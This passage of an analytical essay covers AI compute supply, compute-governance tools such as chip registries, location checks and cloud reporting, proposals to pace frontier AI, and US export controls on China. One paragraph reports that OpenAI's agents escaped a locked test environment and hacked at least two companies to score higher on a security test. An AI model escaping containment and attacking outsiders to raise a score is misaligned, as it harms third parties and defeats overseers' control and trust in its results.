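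Spending on agents doesn't show how much research they do, because a more expensive model raises spending even if the agents achieve no more. OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but it also had much more compute by then. Epoch AI measured output in the public code for OpenAI's Codex agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of contributors' working days produced code that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

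Agents still need help with many tasks. In October, agents working without human intervention completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Making such code more efficient is one of the main ways to get more from existing chips.

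An event in August suggests that OpenAI's researchers wanted to run more experiments than their chips allowed. New security rules restricted work on Astra, and the following week the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of its class fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the freed chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop, so compute was scarce by the idle-stock test. The episode does not show whether the replacement experiments were as valuable, but OpenAI expects that compute "may become more important over time" as other limits on research ease.

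AI labour also uses chips. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, $600 a day would rent ten of them around the clock. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports usage of $23,000 a day for the heaviest users, which would rent about 380. Suppose OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who used an average of $2,000 a day each. If customer prices covered only the chip rental, their agents would occupy about 67,000 H100s, or 4% of the company's compute at the end of 2025. If usage kept doubling every month, the agents would need more than all of that compute after five months. Cheaper models would postpone that point, but scarce chips would still limit the supply of AI research labour.

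Over the next year or two, automated research could plausibly make up for much of a moderate slowdown in compute growth, because developers can still choose many of their experiments better and improve much of their code. The evidence that it could replace new chips altogether is much weaker. TasteVal shows large savings only on small, easily scored problems, and OpenAI's figures show that the company quickly finds uses for any compute it can free.

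### Software, chip design and chip production

AI can also help increase the supply of compute. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. Each loop has its own physical delays.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main physical delays |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data and code | Hours to weeks for experiments; weeks or months for a large training run |
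| Chip technology | Chip designs and manufacturing methods | At least a year to design a chip at present; about 16 weeks to make and ship it |
| Chip production | The number of fabs and machines | 12 to 18 months for lithography machines; 2 to 3 years to build a fab, or 4 to 5 with permits |

The software loop is the fastest because new software runs on existing chips, but AI may speed up only part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of two necessary processes that each use half of the total compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for one of them to zero, total efficiency only doubles. Some code also has little room to improve. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. The paper therefore predicts growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI has not improved limit it. Davidson and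 Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* likewise includes a limit on how far software can improve.

In the chip technology loop, AI can shorten the design stage but not the weeks a wafer spends in the fab. If design takes twelve months and production takes four, a new chip takes sixteen months. Cutting design to one month reduces the total to five, which makes the whole cycle only about three times as fast. If engineers find an error in the finished silicon, they need another production run. Better-designed chips would still compete for the same wafers and memory.

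The chip production loop is the slowest, and part of it is already running. AI companies earn money from better models and spend it on more chips, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* counts as a feedback loop in its own right. Money cannot quickly shorten the waits for Zeiss's optics or a new cleanroom, and software cannot do the physical construction. AI could help plan factories, find faults in production and eventually control robots that build them, but those robots would first have to be built in factories of their own. A fab that AI helped plan in early 2027 would still open in 2029 or 2030 at the usual pace of construction.

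## Which inputs could be used to oversee AI development

The slow, physical steps in making chips also give governments control points, which are places where they can observe or restrict AI development. An input can limit progress without being a good control point. Electricity, for example, held back data centres in 2025, but a developer who cannot get a grid connection can generate power on site. EUV machines probably don't limit the number of AI chips today, but they are a good control point because one company makes all of them and they would be hard to hide.

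Scarcity matters to a government only if it wants to slow development, not just observe it, because cutting the supply of an input has no effect until that input becomes the binding constraint. In the earlier example, where memory was the limit, removing half the logic dies would leave output unchanged.

Some controls also take years to work. If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines at the end of 2026, chipmakers would still have about 340. By Patel's figures, those machines could make enough chips for about 100 gigawatts of AI data centres a year if they made nothing else. But a halt in chip sales would affect developers within months.

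### What makes an input governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, list four properties that make an input suitable for oversight:

- **Detectability:** outsiders can find large amounts of it. A big training run needs thousands of chips in a building that draws tens of megawatts.
- **Excludability:** someone can stop others from using it. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user.
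- **Quantifiability:** inspectors can measure it, for example by counting chips and looking up their rated speed.
- **Supply chain concentration:** few companies make it, so a government has few to deal with.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" rates compute high on detectability, excludability, quantifiability and concentration of supply. It rates data low on detectability and concentration, and algorithms low on detectability and excludability, since anyone can copy a published method. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled people are hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit what governments can do to control them.

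Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, a physical input that governments can count even after the knowledge of how to use it has spread. Models and algorithms are harder to control than nuclear weapons because they are digital, as Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison argued in 2023 about AI in general.

The list should also include durability, which is how long an input stays hard to replace. Hughes's theory predicts that engineers design around a lag they cannot repair, and a lag imposed by a government gives them the same incentive. The table divides compute into its components and rates each on all five properties, based on judgement rather than measurement.

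| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | High: each fills several planes | High: ASML has to install them | High: only a few hundred exist | High: one maker | High: a rival would need many years |
| Logic chips | Medium: clusters are visible, single chips are easy to smuggle | High: the holder can cut off users | High: countable, with known speeds | High: TSMC makes nearly all | Medium: older processes can replace some |
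| HBM and packaging | Medium: hidden inside finished chips | Medium: suppliers can refuse sales but cannot recall parts | High: countable stacks and wafers | High: three memory makers; TSMC leads in packaging | Medium: designers can use less memory |
| Power | High: large sites need large connections | Medium: grids can refuse, but sites can generate their own | High: metered | Low: many utilities and equipment makers | Low: many substitutes |
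| Cooling | Medium: visible, but ordinary data centres have it too | Low: pumps and heat exchangers are common goods | Medium: shows heat, not what chips compute | Low: many makers | Low: air, water and chillers can replace one another |
| Networks | Medium: equipment is indoors and fibre is buried | Medium: few makers of fast switches, many of slower ones | Medium: capacity is measurable, use is harder | Medium: a few firms dominate switches and lasers | Low: newer training methods need less bandwidth |
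| Data | Low: copying leaves little trace | Medium: owners can withhold only private data | Medium: text is countable, quality is not | Low: millions of sources | Low: models can generate more |

EUV machines rate highest for oversight, but their locations don't show who is training which model. Tracking logic chips is more useful for that. HBM is unusual in late 2026 because it is very scarce and its production is highly concentrated, so restricting it would reduce chip output almost immediately. Power is more useful for finding AI data centers than for stopping them.

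### A registry of new chips

A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip, in roughly these steps:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip an identity that is hard to remove or copy. One idea is to use tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint.
2. Every seller and reseller reports each transfer.
3. The registry adds up each owner's chips, for example in H100-equivalents.
4. Auditors visit a random sample of owners and check the chips against the records.

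If a chip is missing, its last registered owner has to explain what happened to it. Building a secret fab to make unregistered chips would be extremely difficult anywhere near the state of the art. Auditors could detect under-reporting at a known fab by comparing its reported output with the materials it buys.

The objection that comes up first is that millions of chips are already in use. Growth makes this less serious. If the stock of AI chips grows g-fold a year and none retire, a registry of new chips covers this share of the stock after t years:

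share = 1 − 1/g^t

If the stock of chips triples each year, two-thirds of chips are new after one year and eight-ninths after two. Owners could also register the chips they already have. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The last row shows the result if these five companies register their old chips and still own 71% of the world's AI compute when the registry starts.

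| Growth of the stock | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold a year | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 2.5-fold a year | 60% | 84% | 94% |
| 3-fold a year | 67% | 89% | 96% |
| 3-fold, with old chips of the five largest owners | 90% | 97% | 99% |

A registry could cover most chips and still miss a dangerous number. Suppose the world has 60 million H100-equivalents when the registry starts, three times the number sold by the end of 2025. If the registry missed 1 per cent of them, those 600,000 could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about a month. The size of the largest cluster someone could build from unregistered chips therefore matters more than the percentage covered. Each year of delay in starting the registry would triple the number of unregistered chips.

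Chip registries are a simple idea, but they are not yet mature. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues considered it an open question how to give each chip an identifier cheaply without damaging it. No public registry exists as of late 2026, so outsiders still have to estimate most developers' chip holdings.

### Checking where a chip is

A registry records where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures the delay:

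greatest possible distance = signal speed × delay / 2

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. A round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server, or within 600 if the signal could have travelled by radio at the speed of light. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem further away than it is.

A smuggler could defeat the location check by extracting the key and putting it in a device near the server, or by disconnecting the chip. The rules would therefore have to treat a chip's failure to respond as a reason to investigate. Measuring delay is easy with existing technology, but it is harder to protect the key from an owner who has the chip in a laboratory. Nvidia developed optional location software in late 2025, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would require location checks for exported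 AI chips.

### Reports from cloud providers

The location of chips reveals little about who uses them, because developers can rent chips from anywhere. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs from cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Those companies already meter chip-hours for billing. A reporting rule would require them to verify each customer's identity, convert chip-hours into computing operations, and report customers whose operations pass a threshold.

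The regulator has to combine reports from different providers. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, and a customer rents 10,000 H100s for 60 days from each of three providers. At full speed, the chips at each provider could do about 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, but together they could do about 1.6 × 10^26. The regulator would notice only if providers had to report customers whose use was well below the threshold.

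Reports could also help after an accident. If investigators traced harm to a particular model, the cloud provider could shut it down quickly, much as web hosts take down illegal sites. Developers that own their chips would have to report on themselves.

Governments have tried some oversight based on computing power. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to notify the US government of training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners to report very large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Accounting for computing power, which such rules rely on, is the most mature of these mechanisms, but the United States would still need a new law to impose a general duty on cloud providers to report large customers.

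### Inspecting large sites

Satellites can find most large data centres, though not what runs inside them. Most big data centres host ordinary servers, and an owner could put chips underground or in a factory at extra cost. Inspectors would compare several kinds of evidence. For example, suppose a registry lists 100,000 Blackwell chips at a site that draws 250 megawatts:

- Electricity for servers, after 14.5% overhead: 250 / 1.145 = 218 megawatts
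- Electricity for the registered chips: 100,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 140 megawatts
- Unexplained: 78 megawatts, enough for about 56,000 more chips

The difference might be ordinary servers, so someone would have to check inside the building. Epoch AI and the IEA already track construction by satellite, so remote observation is fairly mature. On-site inspection is technically simple, but inspectors would need a legal right of entry and a way to protect trade secrets.

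### Verifying what chips are used for

A chip receives a long series of instructions too basic to show what they are for. Sastry and colleagues suggest looking at a cluster's patterns of activity instead. Clusters serving customers need constant internet traffic, while training clusters usually read data stored on site. This test has become less reliable since 2024, because reinforcement learning uses much of its compute to generate answers, as serving customers does.

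Signed logs would provide stronger evidence. The chips would regularly record a fingerprint of the model during training, and the developer would keep the records. An inspector could then choose short segments at random, rerun them on trusted chips and compare the results. If 5% of the segments were false, checking 60 would catch at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.95^60 = 95%

Chips can round numbers slightly differently, so the comparison needs some tolerance, which someone cheating could try to exploit. Logs also cover only the chips that inspectors know about.

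Workload verification is the least mature of these mechanisms and is still mostly a research problem, but it would be the most valuable for an international agreement. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of a "missile gap" led the United States to build more missiles. Sastry and colleagues warn that secrecy about large computing projects could cause a similar race, though they add that more openness could make a race worse in some cases.

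### Smaller sites and more efficient training

Developers could avoid rules written for single data centres by splitting training among several sites. Biden's order applied to clusters in one data centre capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. It would not have covered two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each. Regulators could close this gap by counting all the chips a developer uses across its sites. The largest dispersed runs would still be easy to notice because of the power each site would need. Epoch AI's hypothetical 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites would need more than 400 megawatts at each. Runs over the public internet are harder to detect but have so far been much smaller.

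Falling compute needs are a more serious problem. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 43,000 H100s running for three months and drawing about 54 megawatts. If algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient each year, the same result will take 1,000 H100s and little more than a megawatt three years later. A fixed compute threshold would then miss that run, while a threshold that falls each year would cover a growing number of ordinary companies.

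One reply is that oversight can give society time to prepare defences, because developers with the most compute reach a new capability before others do. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving defensive projects priority on the most powerful computers. Gundlach and colleagues provide some further support with their finding that the largest efficiency gains grow with compute. But the reply is convincing only if defenders use the time well, and the extra time doesn't help with dangers that arise within the company that reaches the capability first.

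Compute is also a poor guide to some risks. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than its general one. About 43 H100s could perform that many operations in three months, too few to detect by satellite or power use. Once a model exists, a copy may need only a few chips to run, so compute oversight works much better on development than on use. Regulators in other fields also control inputs when misuse could be catastrophic. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, covers the precursors of chemical weapons as well as the weapons.

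### Power, privacy and ordinary users

A body that could approve or refuse the use of large amounts of compute would have great power over the AI industry. It might favour established companies or serve a government's political aims. Its records would also attract spies, and its staff could take what they learned to a competitor or another country. Collecting information without requiring licences carries less risk, but the information could still leak. Splitting authority between bodies and publishing the criteria for decisions would help, but would make decisions slower.

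A chip registry could leave out most ordinary users by exempting consumer devices such as gaming chips, as the 2022 US export rules did. Similarly, American businesses have to report cash payments above $10,000, which leaves most purchases unaffected. But as consumer chips become more powerful, the exemption will cover more capable computers.

Identity and location checks would have a small direct cost. Even at $100 per chip, they would add only 0.3% to the price of a $34,000 chip. Limits on production would hurt users more by making AI services scarcer or more expensive, although phone and PC buyers might gain because they now compete with AI companies for memory.

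### Proposals to pace AI development

Interest in these tools grew in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to score higher on a security test. Sam Altman then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

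A week after the disclosure, employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counts 1,224 signers and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The request is evidence that many people in the industry do not think the tools are ready.

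The signers were not necessarily asking for a halt. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes one of them, Dean Ball, describing a temporary slowdown to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate".

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower growth in capabilities. Later that month six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as reported by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation, while rejecting a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. Parekh sets out the details, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

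- Developers would assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like that of employees.
- Developers would have to wait before using a significantly stronger model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
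- Developers could not train or deploy models beyond set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

Compute oversight could support some of these rules more than others. Regulators could use chip counts and cloud reports to learn of a large training run before it starts, and companies would find it harder to train a model in secret. These records cannot show whether a company is using a model for capabilities research or for safety research, which Anthropic would still allow during its own waiting period. Telling the two apart would require evaluators inside the company, and Anthropic has begun working with some.

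Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. If a company finishes a significantly stronger model every six months, a 14-day wait would lengthen its cycle by at most 8%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half. The actual delays would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog.

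Others object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A legal requirement enforced by outsiders would partly answer this objection, unless the leading companies wrote the rules.

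David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls the November plan "regulatory capture". He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, while the rules do "not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September he had argued for product liability instead of an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

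Fixed compliance costs are a strong argument against rules that cover every model, but a weak one against rules limited to the frontier. At $2.40 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10^26 operations costs over $220 million in chip rental alone, so a developer working at that scale could afford several million for testing. Legislators would still have to decide whether a small firm that adapts a frontier model takes on the original developer's duties. Exempting small models altogether would also leave a gap in oversight, because users can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

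Amodei replies that companies should face liability as well as regulation, and that obeying the rules should not protect them from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but insufficient.

US export controls are the main existing attempt to control AI development through chips and chipmaking machines. Amodei wants the United States to keep them while working with China on safety, and he supports three bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act. Eleven weeks after his September essay, the United States had passed no new law to pace AI development.

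## What export controls on chips have shown

The US-led controls on China's access to technology are the largest test so far of using a scarce input as a control point. They began with lithography machines and now extend to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The controls have made computing power scarce in China. It is harder to tell how much they have slowed Chinese AI, because the US government has reversed several of them and Chinese companies have found ways around others.

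### From lithography machines to rented chips

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. It would need an export licence, which the Dutch government has withheld since 2019 under American pressure. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, restricted advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the H100's links to other chips and sold the result in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. BIS extended the restrictions to the H800 in October 2023.

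| Date | Step | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dutch government withholds a licence for EUV | Lithography machines |
| October 2022 | First broad US controls | Advanced chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Tighter thresholds | Chips such as the H800 |
| December 2024 | New controls on memory | HBM and more equipment |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, never enforced | Chips worldwide and some model weights |
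| January 2026 | Looser licensing | H200-class chips |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Chips abroad that Chinese companies rent |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest rule, describes the expansion of export controls since 2022 as coming "in fits and starts". The largest reversal was of BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have created tiered licensing for chips in every country. Industry and US allies protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

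In January 2026 a rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 or H200 does about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6.5 terabytes a second, which includes the H200 but not Blackwell.

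Exporters also had to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders or divert foundry capacity from American customers. That condition makes sense when production is the limit, because every H200 for China uses memory and packaging that could have gone into another customer's chip. Shipments of a product to China could not exceed half of what US customers had received.

The remote-access rule took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS (2026) gives its purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo:

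12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

At 30% of peak speed, 750 H100s would do about 1.7 × 10^24 operations in three months, roughly 1/300 of the number used to train Grok 4. The threshold therefore allows ordinary business use but not frontier training.

According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the chips in linked data centres, which Biden's 2023 order did not. It is less clear whether sites that exchange updates only occasionally, as in DiLoCo, would count as linked. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American buyers.

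### The annual defence bill

Congress is close to writing some of these controls into law. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the annual defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed adding a group of chip measures to the bill, according to Political Wire (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

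Scott's was the last approval that the measures needed to join the package, Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported the next day. Congress had not yet passed the bill. It would include:

- **The AI Overwatch Act**, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
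- **The Chip Security Act**, which would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- **The MATCH Act**, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

Negotiators softened the MATCH Act, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban. Servicing matters because restricting it is one of the few ways to affect machines a Chinese fab already owns. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected to all three measures in July.

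### Stockpiles, smuggling and data centres abroad

Advance notice of an export control encourages buyers to stock up. BIS published its restrictions on HBM at the beginning of December 2024 and gave exporters until the end of the month to comply. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month for about $1.4 billion. The stacks cost about $200 each, less than half the price of those on a B300, so they were probably older and smaller.

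Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI processor, uses eight stacks and does about 780 trillion operations a second. If Huawei could get enough logic dies, the December shipments would equip

7,000,000 / 8 = 875,000 processors

or about 680,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 3% of the AI computing power that the five biggest chip designers had sold by the end of 2025, but enough to repeat Grok 4's training in a month. A stockpile loses value quickly when demand is growing. If Chinese demand triples each year, memory that would last twelve months at today's rate would last only four at next year's.

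Smuggling is harder to measure because everyone involved hides it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing in December that computers containing its chips reach China illegally. Even a small amount of smuggling matters, since half a percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be enough to train a model like Grok 4.

Renting chips abroad has been simpler. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. After the November rule, Asian data centres began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of a B300 fell 7% in less than a month, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. A sudden loss of Chinese customers would lower prices, though one month's change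 could have other causes.

Licensed sales have mattered less than the January rule suggested. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 under licence, although it still earned $2.4 billion in its latest quarter from less advanced chips for China.

### The lag of open-weight models

Many analysts judge the controls by how far Chinese models trail American ones. They usually estimate this from the lag of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months since January, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025. The average gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

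Four months looks small for a country that cannot legally buy the best chips. At the growth rates used earlier, training compute rises fivefold a year and algorithms become 3.5 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 17.5-fold. A developer with equally good algorithms but a tenth of the training compute would be behind by

ln 10 / ln 17.5 = 0.8 years

or about ten months. Chinese developers could therefore be much shorter of compute than a four-month lag implies, if something else is helping them.

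One such aid is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on answers from a more capable one. Distillation passes on some of what American companies paid to discover, so the lag depends partly on access to American models rather than to chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have been making distillation harder. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times reports that a person familiar with the matter partly blamed the measures against distillation and said the remote-access rule could push the release into 2027. A longer lag next year would therefore have at least two causes, these measures and the remote-access rule.

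The measure also compares released models, while American developers keep stronger ones for internal use, and it leaves out Chinese models that are not open. It doesn't count how many customers a developer can serve, which a chip shortage may affect before it affects the developer's best model. The same lag in months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. With a four-month lag, the leading models can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long if time horizons double every seven months, and 2.2 times as long if they double every 3.6 months.

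Release schedules are more direct evidence. Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. If each model were four months behind at release, it would be ten months behind just before its replacement arrived with a six-month interval, and sixteen months behind with a one-year interval. The national lag would grow by less, because the best Chinese model at any moment may come from another company. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

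### Where Chinese effort has gone

Hughes's theory predicts that effort and money flow to the lagging component. *Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026), an overview by the think tank CEIAS, identifies lithography and memory as hard limits on Chinese AI chips. Both have attracted a lot of work.

EUV is the most ambitious case. A state-backed team in Shenzhen has reportedly built a machine that generates EUV light but has made no working chips. Pao (2025), in *Made-in-China EUV machine targets AI chip output by 2028*, cites sources who thought 2030 was more realistic than the official 2028 target for chip output.

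In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt EUV light source that is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). ASML expects a machine with a 1,000-watt source to process 330 wafers an hour. Exposure time grows as power falls, so a similar machine with a 15-watt source would process perhaps 5 to 10 an hour. South Korean specialists quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) saw such announcements partly as political signals and partly as bids for funding, and doubted that China could build a viable machine within a decade. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each of its EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

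China has made more practical progress with older DUV machines. In July 2026 a state-backed company began mass-producing the immersion type, with the first units going to the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). A month earlier, the AI Futures Project had forecast that commercial-scale production would not begin until the mid-2030s. The forecast may still prove right about scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130. If Chinese output doubled every year, it would take nearly five years to reach 130.

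Other researchers have tried to avoid EUV by drawing patterns with an electron beam, which requires no mask. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* describes this method as too slow for mass-producing AI chips because the beam covers the wafer point by point.

Huawei announced in 2025 that its next processors would use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) of its own design. It has also tried to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which joins 384 of its 910C processors, does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic as a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

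| | CloudMatrix 384 | Blackwell rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 |
| Operations per second | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.8 × 10^17 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| HBM stacks | 3,072 | 576 |

For the same amount of arithmetic, Huawei's system uses 2.3 times the power and 3.2 times as many stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), though the stacks are smaller. The extra power is a sensible trade because China has plenty of electricity, but the extra HBM is less so because it moves the shortage from one controlled input to another.

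Model developers are also using chips more sparingly. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, developers have responded to the chip shortage partly by improving software, which export controls on chips do not cover.

Chinese effort has therefore gone where Hughes would expect, but the prediction that the lag moves has held up less well. Despite heavy state funding, lithography still limits Chinese chipmakers seven years after the Dutch government withheld the export licence. Defenders of the theory can reply that a full round of new suppliers for such a complex machine takes longer than seven years. That reply would be much weaker if China still had no working EUV production in the late 2030s.

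### Time bought or substitution encouraged

Supporters of the controls argue that they have given the United States more time, while critics argue that they have pushed China into building an industry that will escape American influence. Supporters can be right in the short run and critics later, because companies can usually replace restricted products more easily when they have longer to adjust.

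For now, export controls are limiting Chinese developers, and the best evidence is what those developers do when they have a choice. They have rented Nvidia chips abroad, and other buyers have smuggled them, despite the extra cost and legal risk. According to anonymous sources, Moonshot expects the time between its releases to double, which it would hardly expect if Huawei's chips were a good replacement. That forecast is consistent with how other companies have behaved.

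It is harder to show that the controls sped up substitution. Beijing had made self-sufficiency in chips a priority long before 2022, so much of the investment would have happened anyway. But the controls probably helped Chinese suppliers find customers. SMIC and Hua Hong are now due to receive Chinese machines comparable to one ASML designed in 2008, and a fab that can buy ASML's machines freely has little reason to test those.

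Chinese companies' uneven progress across types of chipmaking equipment suggests that technical difficulty matters more than pressure from export controls. James reports that they have advanced furthest in tools for etching wafers and depositing material on them, and least in lithography, where foreign controls are strictest. If pressure were the main cause of progress, lithography should be catching up fastest. Prototypes and announcements do not support the critics, but a rising share of frontier Chinese models trained on domestic chips made with domestic machines would.

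The value of the delay from export controls depends on how much AI advances during it. At the pace METR currently measures, AI models would be able by late 2029 to complete well-specified software tasks that take a person ten working years, before China is likely to mass-produce chips with its own EUV machines. If that pace continues, a delay of a few years could cover a large part of AI's development, but it would cover much less if progress slowed.

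### From a rival to everyone

Export controls show that a few governments can keep an input away from a large, capable country for years. They provide little evidence about how to slow AI as a whole, because a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to China usually goes to another customer, as with the Asian data centres now seeking American tenants. Limiting everyone would require producing fewer chips or leaving some idle, which no government has tried to do through export controls.

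Chinese companies have strong reasons to evade export controls, because obeying them means losing access to the best chips. Developers would have less reason to evade a worldwide registry, because they could keep using the chips they reported. The evasion seen so far therefore probably overstates what a registry would face, but it may be a fair guide to how developers everywhere would respond to a strict cap. The AI Diffusion Rule came closest to a worldwide system, but it failed politically before anyone could test it.

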